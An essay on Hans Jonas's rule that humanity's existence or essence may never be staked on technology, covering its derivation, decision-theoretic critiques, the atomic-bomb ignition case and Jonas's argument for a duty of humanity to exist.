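# The rule that humanity's existence may never be wagered on technology: Hans Jonas, his critics and frontier AI

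## Where the rule came from

The rule against wagering humanity on technology comes from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993), who proposed it in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The English version reads, "Never must the existence or the essence of man as a whole be made ..." By "man as a whole" Jonas meant the species. An action puts the species' existence at stake if it could lead to extinction. It puts its essence at stake if people could survive but lose what makes them human, which for Jonas was above all the capacity for freedom and responsibility. The rule forbids risking either, however large the possible gain, and taking such a risk breaks the rule even if the outcome is good.

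Dinneen notes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014) that Jonas presented the sentence as the axiom behind a more practical rule: where the stakes are this high, a well-grounded forecast of disaster outweighs an equally well-grounded forecast of benefit. Scholars generally regard Jonas's book as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle in law and politics, though he never used that term.

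Jonas came to ethics late. He grew up in a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach, studied under the philosopher Martin Heidegger, and made his name with work on Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that saw human beings as strangers in an alien world. He left Germany in 1933. In his introduction to the Spanish edition of Jonas's book on responsibility, *El principio de responsabilidad* (1995), Andrés Sánchez Pascual recounts that Jonas told friends he would return only as a member of an army. He returned in 1945 with the Jewish Brigade of the British forces and learned that his mother had died in Auschwitz. Heidegger had joined the Nazi Party, and Jonas never forgave him. In *Responsibility*, Chernilo (2017) writes that this left the question of what philosophical genius is worth if the philosopher's most basic moral intuitions fail. The war had also cut Jonas off from libraries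 and turned his attention to the living body, the subject of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 to 1976, and after decades of writing in English he went back to German for the book on responsibility.

### The short reach of earlier ethics

Much of the book's first chapter comes from an address Jonas gave in Los Angeles, which the journal *Social Research* printed in 1973. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how humans cross the winter sea, snare birds and plough the earth year after year. But in the poem the earth is never worn out, and nothing suggests that the sea could run out of fish. People could build a city and lose it again without changing the order of nature around it.

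Under those conditions, Jonas argued, moral thinkers could safely leave much out. Technical dealings with the non-human world, apart from medicine, raised no moral question because they did nature no lasting harm. Human nature was a given, so nobody had to decide whether to alter it. Morality dealt with the near effects of an act, among people alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means both presuppose that the people concerned already exist. Any person of good will knew enough to act well without experts. If a careful and well-meant act turned out badly much later, no one held the agent responsible.

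In Jonas's account, modern technology removed these conditions. The biosphere proved vulnerable, so people became responsible for it. The effects of technology now spread across the globe and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate. Each step changes the conditions for the next, so later actors face a situation that the first actors never saw, and experience is a poor guide to it. Since the power to act has outgrown the ability to predict, Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out what they are doing, and that where they cannot, their ignorance is "itself a reason for responsible restraint". His 1979 prohibition is a much stricter version of this idea.

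The publisher's description of Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* lists nuclear war, ecological ravage and genetic engineering as the developments behind the book. A nuclear war would be sudden, and the people with the power to start one have every reason to fear it. Jonas thought this ordinary fear could go most of the way toward preventing one. According to Dinneen, he worried more about gradual catastrophe, in which production, consumption and population keep growing until they cross some threshold and set off processes that continue by their own momentum. Nobody decides to wager humanity's existence in such a case. The risk comes from a great many actions that each look harmless, which makes the prohibition harder to apply than its wording suggests.

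The other half of the rule, which protects humanity's essence, applies to technologies such as genetic engineering. In the address, Jonas gave three examples of technology turned on human beings themselves. If medicine abolished death, people would have to stop having children, and the world would lose the newcomers who see it with fresh eyes. Drugs or electrodes that relieve mental patients could also help schools or employers manage difficult people, replacing appeals to people's own motives with a mechanism. Genetic control would allow some people to redesign their descendants, and Jonas asked who would choose the design and by what standards.

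Humanity survives in all three examples, but people could lose the ability to act freely and answer for what they do. This half of the rule is much harder to apply because a loss of essence is a matter of judgement, unlike extinction, which is a plain fact. Jonas himself withheld judgement on longer lives. He admitted a bias against them and claimed only that no earlier ethics could settle the question.

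### The imperative of responsibility

From this diagnosis Jonas derived a general command, the imperative of responsibility. He worded it in four ways:

1. Act in such a way that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
2. Act in such a way that the effects are not "destructive of the future possibility of such life".
3. "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
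4. In choosing now, "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

Jonas treated these as versions of one command, and the second restates the first in negative form. The third is the simplest, but it drops the word "genuine", and on its own it would require only survival. The fourth restores the missing element. The German text, which Gabriel (2018) reproduces in *Hans Jonas*, has *Integrität* (integrity) where the English has "wholeness". In another passage Gabriel selects, Jonas describes the result as an ethics of preservation and prevention that doesn't aim to perfect anyone, and warns that it may still demand more sacrifice than any earlier effort to improve the human lot.

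Jonas set his imperative against Kant's categorical imperative, under which people may act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone. The usual example of a principle that fails is making lying promises, because if everyone made them, nobody would believe them. Jonas objected that this is a test of logical consistency, which a generation could pass while ruining its successors. He saw no contradiction in the idea that humanity will end one day, and therefore none in the idea that people now alive could secure their happiness by making later people miserable or preventing them from existing. For Jonas, the demand that the series of generations continue at all comes from outside the series.

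A Kantian could answer part of this. Kant asked whether a rational agent could *want* a principle to hold for everyone, as well as whether the agent could conceive of it. An agent whose projects outlast a lifetime could hardly want everyone to use up the conditions needed to continue them. But this answer works only for agents who already care about what comes after them, and Jonas thought ethics had no ground for that care. In the address he admitted that he was stuck at this point. Modern science had supplied the new powers and had also worn away the belief that norms could be true. In the book he looked for the missing ground in the metaphysical claim that being is better than nothing.

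The second contrast with Kant is in who acts. A person applying Kant's test imagines everyone behaving in the same way, without supposing that they will. With technology, a whole society really does act, and its combined acts change the conditions of life for all. Kant's test takes place in an instant in one person's head, without regard to actual consequences, while Jonas's depends on consequences and requires people to look ahead to a future they can at least partly predict. He therefore addressed the imperative to public policy more than to private conduct, which seldom has effects on the relevant scale. He saw at once that this was a problem, because elected governments answer to present interests and "the non-existent has no lobby".

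The prohibition on wagering humanity is narrower than the imperative, and Jonas argued for it separately. The imperative appears in the first chapter of the book, and the prohibition in the second, in a discussion of the element of wager in all human action. In the Spanish edition, the first sub-heading of that discussion is the question whether one may include other people's interests in a bet, and the last is the statement that no one may bet the existence of "man".

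The difference matters in practice. The imperative applies to any course that destroys the conditions of human life, including one that is certain to do so and therefore involves no gamble. It is less clear about doubtful cases. Suppose an action would very probably do great good but has one chance in a thousand of ending humanity. Its effects will most likely be compatible with the permanence of human life, so a reader might conclude that the imperative allows it. The prohibition rules it out, because even one chance in a thousand, if there are real grounds for it, makes humanity a stake in the wager.

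Jonas was not the first to treat the end of humanity as a problem for moral philosophy. In the 1950s Günther Anders, who had also studied with Heidegger, wrote about the atomic bomb as a product whose effects its makers could not imagine. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, places Anders among the post-war writers whose questions were close to those of today's research on existential risk, meaning dangers that could extinguish humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Jonas saw a gap between power and foresight, similar to the gap Anders saw between what people can make and what they can imagine. But Jonas's book drew a strong response in West Germany, where awareness of ecological and nuclear dangers was growing, and the environmental movement adopted it as a reference work. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, adds that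 the movement read it selectively. The book's fame did not come from its metaphysics, which Theis considers both the most distinctive and the most problematic part of Jonas's ethics.

### Risk, uncertainty and two ways of choosing

Much of the later argument over the prohibition uses terms from decision theory, the formal study of choice. In decision theory, a *risk* is a danger whose probability is known, like a loss at roulette, and *uncertainty* means facing a danger without knowing its probability. The long-range effects of new technology mostly fall under uncertainty, if Jonas was right that prediction lags behind technical power.

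The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One common rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Another rule, *maximin*, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of the probabilities.

A farmer has to choose between two kinds of seed and knows that a drought happens one year in ten. The figures are in tonnes of grain.

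| | Normal year (probability 0.9) | Drought (probability 0.1) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old seed | 40 | 30 | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39 | 30 |
| New seed | 100 | 0 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 0 |

Expected value favours the new seed, by 90 tonnes to 39. Maximin favours the old seed, because 30 tonnes in a drought is better than none. Maximin is attractive under uncertainty because the farmer could apply it without any idea how often droughts come, whereas calculating expected value requires probabilities. Its weakness is that it would favour the old seed even if a drought came once in a million years.

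Tonnes are arguably the wrong measure, since a farmer with no grain may starve. An expected-value calculation can account for this by giving the empty harvest a large negative value. It can treat human extinction the same way, but as long as the negative value is finite, a large enough prize or a small enough probability of extinction will make the gamble worth taking, and the prohibition rules out any such gamble.

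Jonas's prohibition is narrower than maximin, which requires the cautious option in every choice, down to what to plant in a field. Jonas ruled out only wagers on humanity's existence, so a farmer can obey the prohibition and still plant a new seed.

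## Jonas's argument, step by step

Jonas took a long route to the prohibition. The second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility* starts from how people learn what they value, turns to the weakness of long-range forecasts, and gives a practical rule for acting on them. Only then did Jonas ask what a person may stake in a wager. The prohibition, from which the practical rule is supposed to follow, comes last. In logical order, the argument runs as follows:

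1. People find out what they value when something threatens it, so an ethics for the distant future must begin by imagining what technology could destroy.
2. Nobody can reliably predict the long-range effects of technology, so this ethics needs a rule for acting on uncertain forecasts.
3. Every action puts at stake something that belongs to other people, so ethics cannot forbid all such stakes.
4. A person may stake everything that others have only to avert a supreme evil, never to gain a supreme good.
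5. Technological progress aims to improve a condition that is already bearable, so it does not qualify.
6. Even to avert a supreme evil, nobody may stake humanity as a whole, because humanity has no right to suicide and nobody can consent for people who do not yet exist.
7. Therefore nobody may make humanity's existence or essence a stake in any action.
8. Therefore, where humanity is at stake, a well-grounded forecast of disaster outweighs an equally well-grounded forecast of benefit.

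Jonas also had three separate reasons for the last step, which come before the discussion of wagers in the book.

### Learning from fear

The heuristics of fear is Jonas's method for discovering what deserves protection. He thought people rarely notice a good thing until something threatens it. Without killing, nobody would have thought of life as sacred, and without slavery nobody would have understood the value of freedom. People may never think about their health until they fall ill and can't help thinking about the illness. People also disagree less about evils than about goods. Jonas concluded that "moral philosophy must consult our fears prior to our wishes" (English edition, quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*).

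Unlike killing or slavery, the harm that technology might do to people centuries from now has not yet happened to anyone, and it may resemble nothing in past experience. So, according to Jonas, the first duty of an ethics of the future is to work out these remote effects and picture them.

The second duty is to feel something about the picture. Thomas Hobbes had based morality on the fear of violent death, which nobody needs to cultivate because the danger is close and one's own. Few people feel anything comparable about strangers in the twenty-third century. Jonas wanted people to "educate our soul to a willingness to let itself be affected" by the fortunes of later generations, in the translation quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book in Claremont Review of Books. The fear he meant is an attitude people adopt on purpose, unlike the fright that comes over someone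 in danger.

The imagined disasters don't have to be likely to serve this purpose. Jonas gave Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an example of serious science fiction that serves as a thought experiment. Huxley's characters live in a society that breeds them for their jobs and keeps them content with a drug. Most of them have no complaints, but most readers recoil and realize that they value something besides contentment. They can learn this from the novel even if such a society never exists.

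Jonas himself stated some of the method's limits. He called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, but not the last. What people fear most may not be what most deserves fear. Franzini Tibaldeo adds that some commentators have wrongly taken fear to be the foundation of Jonas's ethics, which rests on a theory about the value of being. Fear only helps people see what is valuable. Jonas also tied the method to his own period. He wrote that there are times when hope and daring should lead, but "Ours is not one of them."

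The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books asked whether people can safely base their standards of well-being on the extreme threats they face. The worry is fair, because fear alerts us to goods whose loss is easy to picture and may miss those that fade without causing alarm. Fear can also be misplaced. Many people recoiled from the first heart transplants and the first test-tube babies, and most of them, or their children, later changed their minds. Revulsion can show that something may be at stake, but a separate argument is needed to show that it is worth protecting. Jonas's method allows for this, since he expected philosophy to supply that argument.

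### The trouble with long-range forecasts

Imagined disasters are enough to discover what people value, but decisions have to rest on what might actually happen, and Jonas doubted that anyone could know this. An engineer needs enough science to make a dam hold water, but judging dams morally would require knowing what thousands of them, together with everything else people build, will do to societies and the living world over generations. Jonas thought this would always take more science than was available at the time, because society and the biosphere are too complex to calculate, people are unpredictable, and nobody can foresee an invention without already having invented it.

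He saw how people would exploit this weakness. If a disaster is only possible, so are other outcomes, and anyone with an interest in a project can choose the most favorable forecast. Or they can say that nobody knows enough to justify giving up a definite benefit to avoid an indefinite danger, and that there will be time to make corrections later. People would then not apply the principles until it was too late.

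Jonas treated the uncertainty itself as a reason for a rule. In the German text that Gabriel reproduces, people must give the prophecy of doom "mehr Gehör" (more of a hearing) than the prophecy of salvation, which means only that they must listen to it more when they decide. The Spanish translation has "mayor crédito" (more credence), which suggests that they should believe the worse forecast.

Matthew Rendall, a political theorist at Nottingham, also reads the rule as one about action. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), he points out that people who buy fire insurance don't believe their house will burn down next year. They have a good practical reason to act against what they believe. On this reading, a person can follow Jonas's rule and remain an optimist.

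### Three reasons for the priority of the bad prognosis

**Large gambles are more likely to fail than succeed.** Jonas compared an untried venture to a shot at a target, which has one way to hit and countless ways to miss. People can tolerate many misses when the stakes are small, but none when a miss would be irreversible and would affect the foundations of the whole human enterprise. Evolution works despite a huge number of errors because each is small, and it slowly selects the few changes that succeed. Modern technology compresses many small steps into a few enormous ones, which may leave no time to correct a mistake.

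The comparison is weaker than it looks. Engineers aim for particular results, and most of their failures only waste money. Jonas could reply that they aim at immediate effects and leave the remote ones to chance, which is true of much technology. He also makes evolution look safer than it was. Evolution may never have put life as a whole at risk, but most of the species that ever lived are extinct, and the prohibition is meant to protect a species. This first reason still supports taking small, reversible steps where possible, but it doesn't establish that disaster is the likelier outcome of any particular venture.

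**Technological developments acquire momentum.** Jonas thought experience showed that people can't count on being free to fix problems later. Once they start a development for some short-term purpose, it creates conditions that determine how it continues. He wrote that people are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second and all later ones. For instance, a country that builds its suburbs around the car can't easily give up the car once millions of people live there. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to watch over the beginnings of such developments. Here he gave priority to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", as distinct from "mere fearful fantasies".

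"Slaves" is an exaggeration. In 1987, eight years after the book appeared, governments agreed to phase out the refrigerants and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. People can sometimes overcome momentum if the damage shows up early enough and substitutes exist. Extra care at the beginning is still justified, because correction is usually harder later and nobody can tell in advance whether it will be possible.

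**The inheritance at stake makes judgement possible.** Jonas argued that people who want to remake humanity have something to lose, so they can't reasonably gamble on any change as someone with nothing to lose might. They trust their own ability to judge what would be an improvement, which they inherited through evolution. If that inheritance is good enough to qualify them as judges, it is worth preserving, and if it isn't, they have no standing to say what would be better. Jonas allowed for a third position, that nothing in nature has any authority and people may therefore do what they like with it. He found this consistent but thought nobody would entrust humanity's fate to a person who professed it.

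From this he concluded that the capacity for truth, value and freedom is absolute, and that gambling with it risks an infinite loss for only finite gains. To critics who would call him a pessimist, he replied that the greater pessimists are those who think so little of the human condition that they would run any risk to improve it.

This reason goes deeper than the other two, but it proves less than Jonas's language suggests. A person's judgement can be good enough to notice its own flaws. People who know they are bad at arithmetic can buy a calculator without contradicting themselves. So being qualified to judge doesn't mean that one's faculties can't be improved. Jonas's argument is much stronger against gambling with the capacity for judgement itself, because if the gamble failed, nobody would be left who could recognise the failure or repair it.

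### Staking what belongs to others

Jonas next looked for the principle behind these reasons, and found it by thinking about the element of chance in every action. He began with the seemingly obvious rule that people may not bet what isn't theirs.

Taken strictly, this rule would make life impossible. Someone who drives to work puts pedestrians in some danger, and a doctor who stays at home to avoid making mistakes puts patients in danger too. For this reason, Jonas counted deliberate inaction as a kind of action. He accepted that everybody who acts incurs some guilt towards others, and quoted Goethe's remark that whoever acts has no conscience. But he condemned recklessness and arrogance, such as staking something important for a trivial end. People have considerable freedom to be reckless with their own property and even their own lives, but recklessness becomes unacceptable once the bet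 includes someone else's interests.

Jonas considered a rule that no one may stake everything that other people have, above all their lives. He thought this rule held without exception for anyone acting out of self-interest, even to save their own life. But he didn't think it held for someone acting for the sake of the people at risk. His example was a national leader deciding whether to go to war. Nobody, he argued, would deny that leader the right to risk the nation's existence if something extremely grave really is at stake.

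This emergency exception allows the leader to act only under the threat of a terrible future, never in pursuit of a splendid one. Jonas reasons that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. A nation that turns down a chance of glory keeps its ordinary life, while one facing enslavement or massacre is about to lose that life anyway, so it gives up less by gambling.

Jonas wrote that in such a case trying to save what is indispensable could even be a duty. In another passage on politicians, in *Aristotelian Perspectives For Post-modern Reason (i)*, he denied that any general rule could oblige someone to risk fatal mistakes at other people's expense "on the mere criterion of subjective certainty". The two statements are consistent if the duty comes from the emergency and not from the leader's confidence that there is one. Leaders who turn out to be wrong must bear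 the error on their own conscience.

According to Jonas, the exception doesn't cover technology's great ventures, because people don't undertake them to save what exists or to remove what is intolerable. Their aim is meliorism. They undertake them, in the German that Gabriel reproduces, "zur stetigen Verbesserung des je Erreichten", for the steady improvement of whatever has been achieved so far. Jonas objected to risking everything for improvement, though not to improvement itself. People would be risking things they can't do without to gain something they don't need.

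This description of technology is too sweeping. Plenty of research aims to remove something intolerable, such as a fatal childhood disease, and a comfortable professor in New York and a family without clean water might disagree about which conditions are bearable. By Jonas's own wording, a technology that removes the intolerable could fall under the emergency exception. So the rejection of meliorism requires judging each project and its purpose, and can't exclude technology as a class.

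### Why humanity as a whole is different

Jonas held that leaders may risk their city or nation in a desperate gamble only because they know that, if they lose, there will still be human beings and a living world. It follows that they may not use means that could annihilate humanity, even to save the nation.

Jonas supported this limit with an argument about consent and an argument about duty. National leaders act as trustees, and may suppose that the people they decide for would agree to the risk. Future humanity can't consent to never existing or to being dehumanised, and Jonas called it almost lunatic to suppose that it would. He added that even if one could suppose this, one would have to reject the consent, because humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. An individual's right to suicide is debatable because an individual's duty to go on living is conditional, but humanity has no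 such right.

The argument from consent works well against dehumanisation, where later people would exist and live with the result, but badly against sudden extinction, where there would be no later people whose consent had been ignored. The people alive at the time would be victims, but they could in principle all agree to the risk, and Jonas would still forbid it. His case against risking extinction therefore depends entirely on the duty to exist, which at this stage of the book he only said he would demonstrate later.

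The prohibition follows from this duty, and Jonas illustrated it with a medical comparison. An individual patient may choose a promising radical cure that could be fatal, but for humanity, people must prefer inadequate treatments that only ease the condition.

A similar example from Rendall shows how much stricter Jonas's rule is than ordinary caution. A doctor can treat moderate acne with a drug that will relieve it, or with one that has a 90 percent chance of clearing it up and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. Any sensible decision rule favours the first drug, because the extra benefit of the second is tiny compared with the possible loss. When the patient is humanity, Jonas rejects a cure that might kill it even if the illness is serious and the cure is very likely to work.

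### Descartes and Pascal

Jonas compared his rule with two famous arguments from seventeenth-century France. René Descartes, looking for knowledge that nobody could dispute, treated everything doubtful as if it were false. Jonas reversed this for decisions about what to do, where people must treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe of the relevant kind as if it were certain. Both rules are deliberate pretences that guard against one sort of error. Descartes was willing to give up many true beliefs to avoid believing something false, and Jonas was willing to give up many ventures that would have turned out well in order to avoid an irreversible loss.

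The comparison with Blaise Pascal is more delicate, because Jonas called his own rule a kind of Pascalian wager. Pascal argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on eternal life | infinite gain | loss of some brief pleasures |
| Bet on this life | infinite loss | some brief pleasures |

If *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is the value of the pleasures given up, the expected value of betting on eternity is *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c*. This is infinite for any *p* above zero, so Pascal didn't need to know the probability.

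Jonas objected to the top-right entry. If there is no eternity, this life is all there is, and even a short life is infinitely large compared with nothing. So a believer who gives it up also suffers an infinite loss, and the calculation no longer favours either bet. A person would need to believe in eternity already to choose it, and the choice would then not be a wager.

Jonas thought his own rule escaped the objection. He told people not to risk nothingness and offered an ordinary, more or less acceptable future as the alternative, whereas Pascal told them to stake something real on something they can't even imagine. Jonas also rejected Pascal's appeal to self-interest. His rule binds people whether or not they gain by it.

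Jonas is more vulnerable to another objection to Pascal. Rendall cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who imagines somebody ignoring the wager and going for a hamburger. There is some chance that this person will end up believing in God anyway, and any chance multiplied by infinity is infinite, so eating a hamburger has the same infinite expected value as going to church. Jonas's rule would face the same problem if the loss of humanity were literally infinite. Nearly every course of action, including the cautious ones, has some conceivable path to extinction. These would all have an infinite expected loss, and the rule would give no reason to prefer one to another.

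Jonas wrote of infinite losses set against finite gains, but he also wrote that this danger can't be weighed at all. The second claim is easier for him to defend, because it makes the prohibition a limit on what people may trade and doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities by losses. But applying that limit still requires a way to tell which dangers count.

### The argument applied to the first atomic bomb

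During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the explosion could ignite the earth's atmosphere. Rendall thinks Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, was right to take this risk into account even if the chance was only about three in a million. The case suits Jonas's argument well because it involves a war, a new technology and a danger to everyone.

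Jonas's method would have the physicists begin by picturing a fire that spreads through the air and leaves no one alive on either side. They would then see that much more is at stake than the lives a normal weapon endangers. Nobody has yet set off a nuclear explosion, so they can't learn more from experience and have to depend on calculation.

All three reasons for giving more weight to the worse forecast apply to the bomb test. The test was a single large step, and an error that ignited the atmosphere would have left no chance to try again. The project also shows how momentum builds. It began largely from fear that Germany would get the bomb first, yet the physicists tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. And if the atmosphere had burned, nobody would have been left to judge whether the attempt was worth it.

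The next step concerns what the leaders may stake. People living near the test site in New Mexico had no say, though Jonas accepted that action always involves others to some degree. A German atomic bomb was about as clear a case of a supreme evil as a war leader could face, so while that threat lasted, the emergency exception would have let the American president stake a great deal, perhaps even the country's existence. The case for the exception was much weaker after Germany surrendered. But Jonas's rule would not have let him stake humanity's existence in either situation. If the danger to the atmosphere was well grounded, the rule forbade the test, even if the alternative was a Nazi victory.

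An expected-value calculation gives a different answer. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *L* the size of that loss and *G* the gain if all goes well. The test is worth running when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. With *p* at three in a million, this holds as long as extinction is less than about 333,000 times as bad as the evil the bomb would prevent. Someone who thought extinction a thousand times as bad as a Nazi victory, and was sure the bomb would prevent one, would go ahead, but someone who counted all the generations that might still live could easily arrive at a ratio above that threshold and refuse.

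The physicists calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, so the fire would go out. For a follower of Jonas, the deciding question is whether this made the danger a mere fantasy or left a small, well-grounded possibility that the calculation was wrong.

### Does "well-grounded" bring probability back in?

Jonas was inconsistent about which possibilities count. When he introduced the priority of the bad prognosis, he limited it to serious possibilities with sufficient grounds. A few pages later, just after stating the prohibition, he wrote that even "mere possibilities" (*meras posibilidades* in the Spanish edition) of such a catastrophe are unacceptable risks. Without the limit, the prohibition would cover almost everything people do, an objection later critics developed at length. So the limit has to stay, and it needs to be defined.

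The rule could apply only above a minimum probability, perhaps one in a billion. People could then gamble with humanity when the risk was lower, and "never" would mean "not above this level". Jonas gave no such number and would have disliked this reading. He also thought nobody could know the probabilities of long-range effects, which would make a threshold useless in the cases he cared about most.

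Rendall instead asks whether there is a well-developed account of how the action would cause the disaster. Climate change passes this test, because theory and evidence both indicate that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. The worry that television signals might attract hostile aliens, an example Rendall adapts from the philosopher Jon Elster, comes with an account of how it could happen but hardly any evidence. An advantage of this test is that people can apply it without estimating a probability. For example, biologists may understand exactly how a new virus could spread worldwide and still have no idea how likely that is.

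But the atomic bomb shows that a causal account isn't enough. The physicists had one from the start, which is why they did the calculation. They were reassured by evidence that the process would not sustain itself. "Well-grounded" must therefore include some judgement about whether the mechanism would operate, which is hard to distinguish from a rough judgement of probability.

So probability does matter for Jonas, but only for deciding whether a danger counts. Once it counts, people treat it as certain and the size of the prize no longer matters, whereas in an expected-value calculation they weigh the prize together with the probability. This preserves the most distinctive part of the prohibition, that promising a greater benefit can't justify an exception.

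It also creates two problems. First, two projects with almost the same evidence against them could fall on opposite sides of the line, and Jonas would ban one outright and leave the other alone. Second, many small actions might each pass as harmless but together lead to ruin, the gradual catastrophe that worried Jonas most. To deal with this, people would have to apply the test to a whole practice, such as burning fossil fuels, rather than to each act.

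The test is harder still to apply to humanity's essence. Rendall notes that this half of the rule could widen its scope enormously, depending on how one interprets "essence". Two careful observers could accept the same forecast and disagree about whether the outcome would be a disaster.

### Can the exception and the absolute rule both stand?

The emergency exception lets people stake everything to avert a supreme evil, but "everything" here means everything belonging to a particular group, such as a city or a nation. Jonas said explicitly that the exception does not extend to staking humanity's existence, so as written it does not contradict the prohibition.

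The difficulty arises when humanity is already in danger. Suppose an epidemic will certainly kill everyone, and the only treatment will probably stop it but might itself kill everyone. Using the treatment stakes humanity's existence, but doing nothing guarantees extinction, and Jonas had already said that inaction counts as action. If the prohibition applies to both choices, it gives no guidance. The comparison with palliatives doesn't help, because it assumes a patient who can live without the cure.

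The most sensible repair is to read the prohibition as a rule against *making* humanity a stake when it isn't one already. Where it already is, we can apply Jonas's remark that in an emergency it may be right, or even obligatory, to try to save what is indispensable at the risk of losing everything. He made the remark about nations, so this extends his view beyond what he wrote. Another drawback is that people would have to compare the danger of acting with the danger of not acting, and the only obvious way to do this is to ask which is more likely to end in extinction. Probability would then guide the choice between them, as well as deciding whether a danger counts.

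The repair also gives people an incentive to describe an ordinary gamble as a rescue. Someone who wants to build a dangerous technology could say that humanity will perish without it. Jonas's rejection of meliorism helps here because it directs attention to the project's actual purpose. It would also be natural to hold the claimed emergency to the same standard as the danger, so that a merely imaginable threat to humanity couldn't justify creating a well-grounded one.

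### Which steps carry the weight

Jonas could drop several parts of this argument and still keep the prohibition. He thinks fear helps people discover what matters, but someone who reached the same values another way could accept the rest of the argument. His three reasons for giving priority to the bad prognosis support caution about large, irreversible steps. They would persuade many people who think a good enough prospect could justify a tiny risk of extinction, so they can't show that no prospect could.

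The rejection of meliorism is also less important to the absolute rule than its place in the chapter suggests. If nobody may stake humanity even to avert a supreme evil, then nobody may do so for the sake of progress. Outside emergencies in which humanity is already in danger, the rejection matters for wagers with smaller stakes, such as a region or a single generation.

The remaining premise is that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. This duty distinguishes the species from the nation in Jonas's argument, and it is why he would overrule even unanimous consent. Without it, extinction would be an exceptionally large loss, but people could still ask whether some gain or a low enough probability made the risk worthwhile. Jonas knew he had not yet justified this premise. At the end of the discussion, he admitted that he had assumed throughout, without proving it, that people are responsible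 for what will be.

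## Why humanity ought to go on existing

Jonas still had to explain why there should be human beings at all. People who hope that humanity continues usually expect future lives to be worth living, but Jonas had given up that justification. In his 1972 address, he wrote that the series of generations ought to go on "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness", and even if people mostly behaved badly. So he had to show that the existence of human beings is good however their lives turn out.

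The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked why there is something rather than nothing. Theis explains that Jonas changed this into the question of whether there *ought* to be something rather than nothing. Jonas was looking for a justification rather than the cause Leibniz had sought. If a thing ought to exist, it must have value, and Jonas needed a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, because the duty was supposed to bind even people who care nothing about the future. He looked for this value in living things.

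### Purposes in living things

A mouse, unlike a stone, has to act to go on existing. It must keep taking in food and air, and it stays the same mouse only by constantly replacing the matter in its body. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The mouse is free because it doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter, and needy because it must always find more. As Chernilo explains, Jonas concluded that every organism, however simple, works to continue its own existence and so has that existence as a purpose.

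In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas began with man-made things such as hammers, whose purposes belong to whoever makes or uses them. A cat has purposes of its own. It lies in wait to pounce, pounces to kill, and kills to eat. It presumably doesn't plan this, so Jonas concluded that purposes don't require conscious intention. He also argued that because humans act for purposes and evolved from simpler things, and because nature is continuous, something like purpose must already exist in the nature that produced them.

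That last step is doubtful. A lake is wet although no single water molecule is, and purposes might likewise appear only when matter is organised in a certain way. Jonas answered that nobody could understand how striving arose from something that didn't strive, but this may only mean that nobody understands it yet. Theis also finds that Jonas wavered, allowing in the book that life may have begun by pure chance but attributing a latent subjectivity to matter in a later work.

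The philosopher Strachan Donnelley defends Jonas's method in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*. People know from their own experience that they act for purposes, and Donnelley argues that a theory of nature that excludes purposes explains this evidence away. Jonas's argument about humanity requires only that organisms have purposes, which is much easier to accept than that stones or molecules do.

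### Why having purposes is better than having none

Once a creature has purposes, things can go well or badly for it. Catching a mouse is good for the cat and bad for the mouse. But these values are relative. A crowbar can be excellent for burglary, but that gives nobody a reason to help the burglar. Jonas tried to get beyond relative values by claiming that the *capacity* to have purposes is good in itself, whatever the purposes are.

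*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs one of Jonas's arguments that humanity ought to go on existing. Only something that exists can have value or disvalue, so nothingness has neither. A world with living things in it may contain a great deal of both, but it at least makes the difference between them possible. Jonas held that this possibility is itself a value, "the value of all values", and makes any such world absolutely preferable to nothing.

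Jonas also argued that anyone who tries to show that the world would be better without purposes is themselves pursuing a purpose. He called this a paradox and concluded that people must accept the superiority of purpose as an axiom.

I don't think either argument succeeds.

A lottery that hands out both prizes and fines isn't worth entering merely because you could win a prize. A pessimist such as Arthur Schopenhauer could agree that nothingness has no value and still prefer it, because nobody suffers in it. As for the paradox, a liquidator can work to end all work at a company without contradiction.

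Jonas admitted this weakness in a footnote that Theis quotes. He wrote that his reasoning resembles an *ad hominem* argument because it exploits people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives, but he hoped that the preference was right.

### Responsibility and the idea of man

Even if the axiom is true, it doesn't protect humanity in particular, because the world would still contain purposes if human beings died out and mice survived. Jonas therefore needed something that only human beings have, and he chose responsibility. Unlike a cat, which can't ask whether it should spare a mouse, a person can see that another creature's life matters to that creature and hold back, even when this means giving something up.

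According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, Jonas thought that responsibility arises when something vulnerable comes within a person's power. Anyone who can take responsibility is then obliged to do so. But responsibility requires somebody who can bear it. Jonas concluded that the first duty of responsible beings is to ensure that others like them will exist in the future, so that responsibility doesn't disappear from the world.

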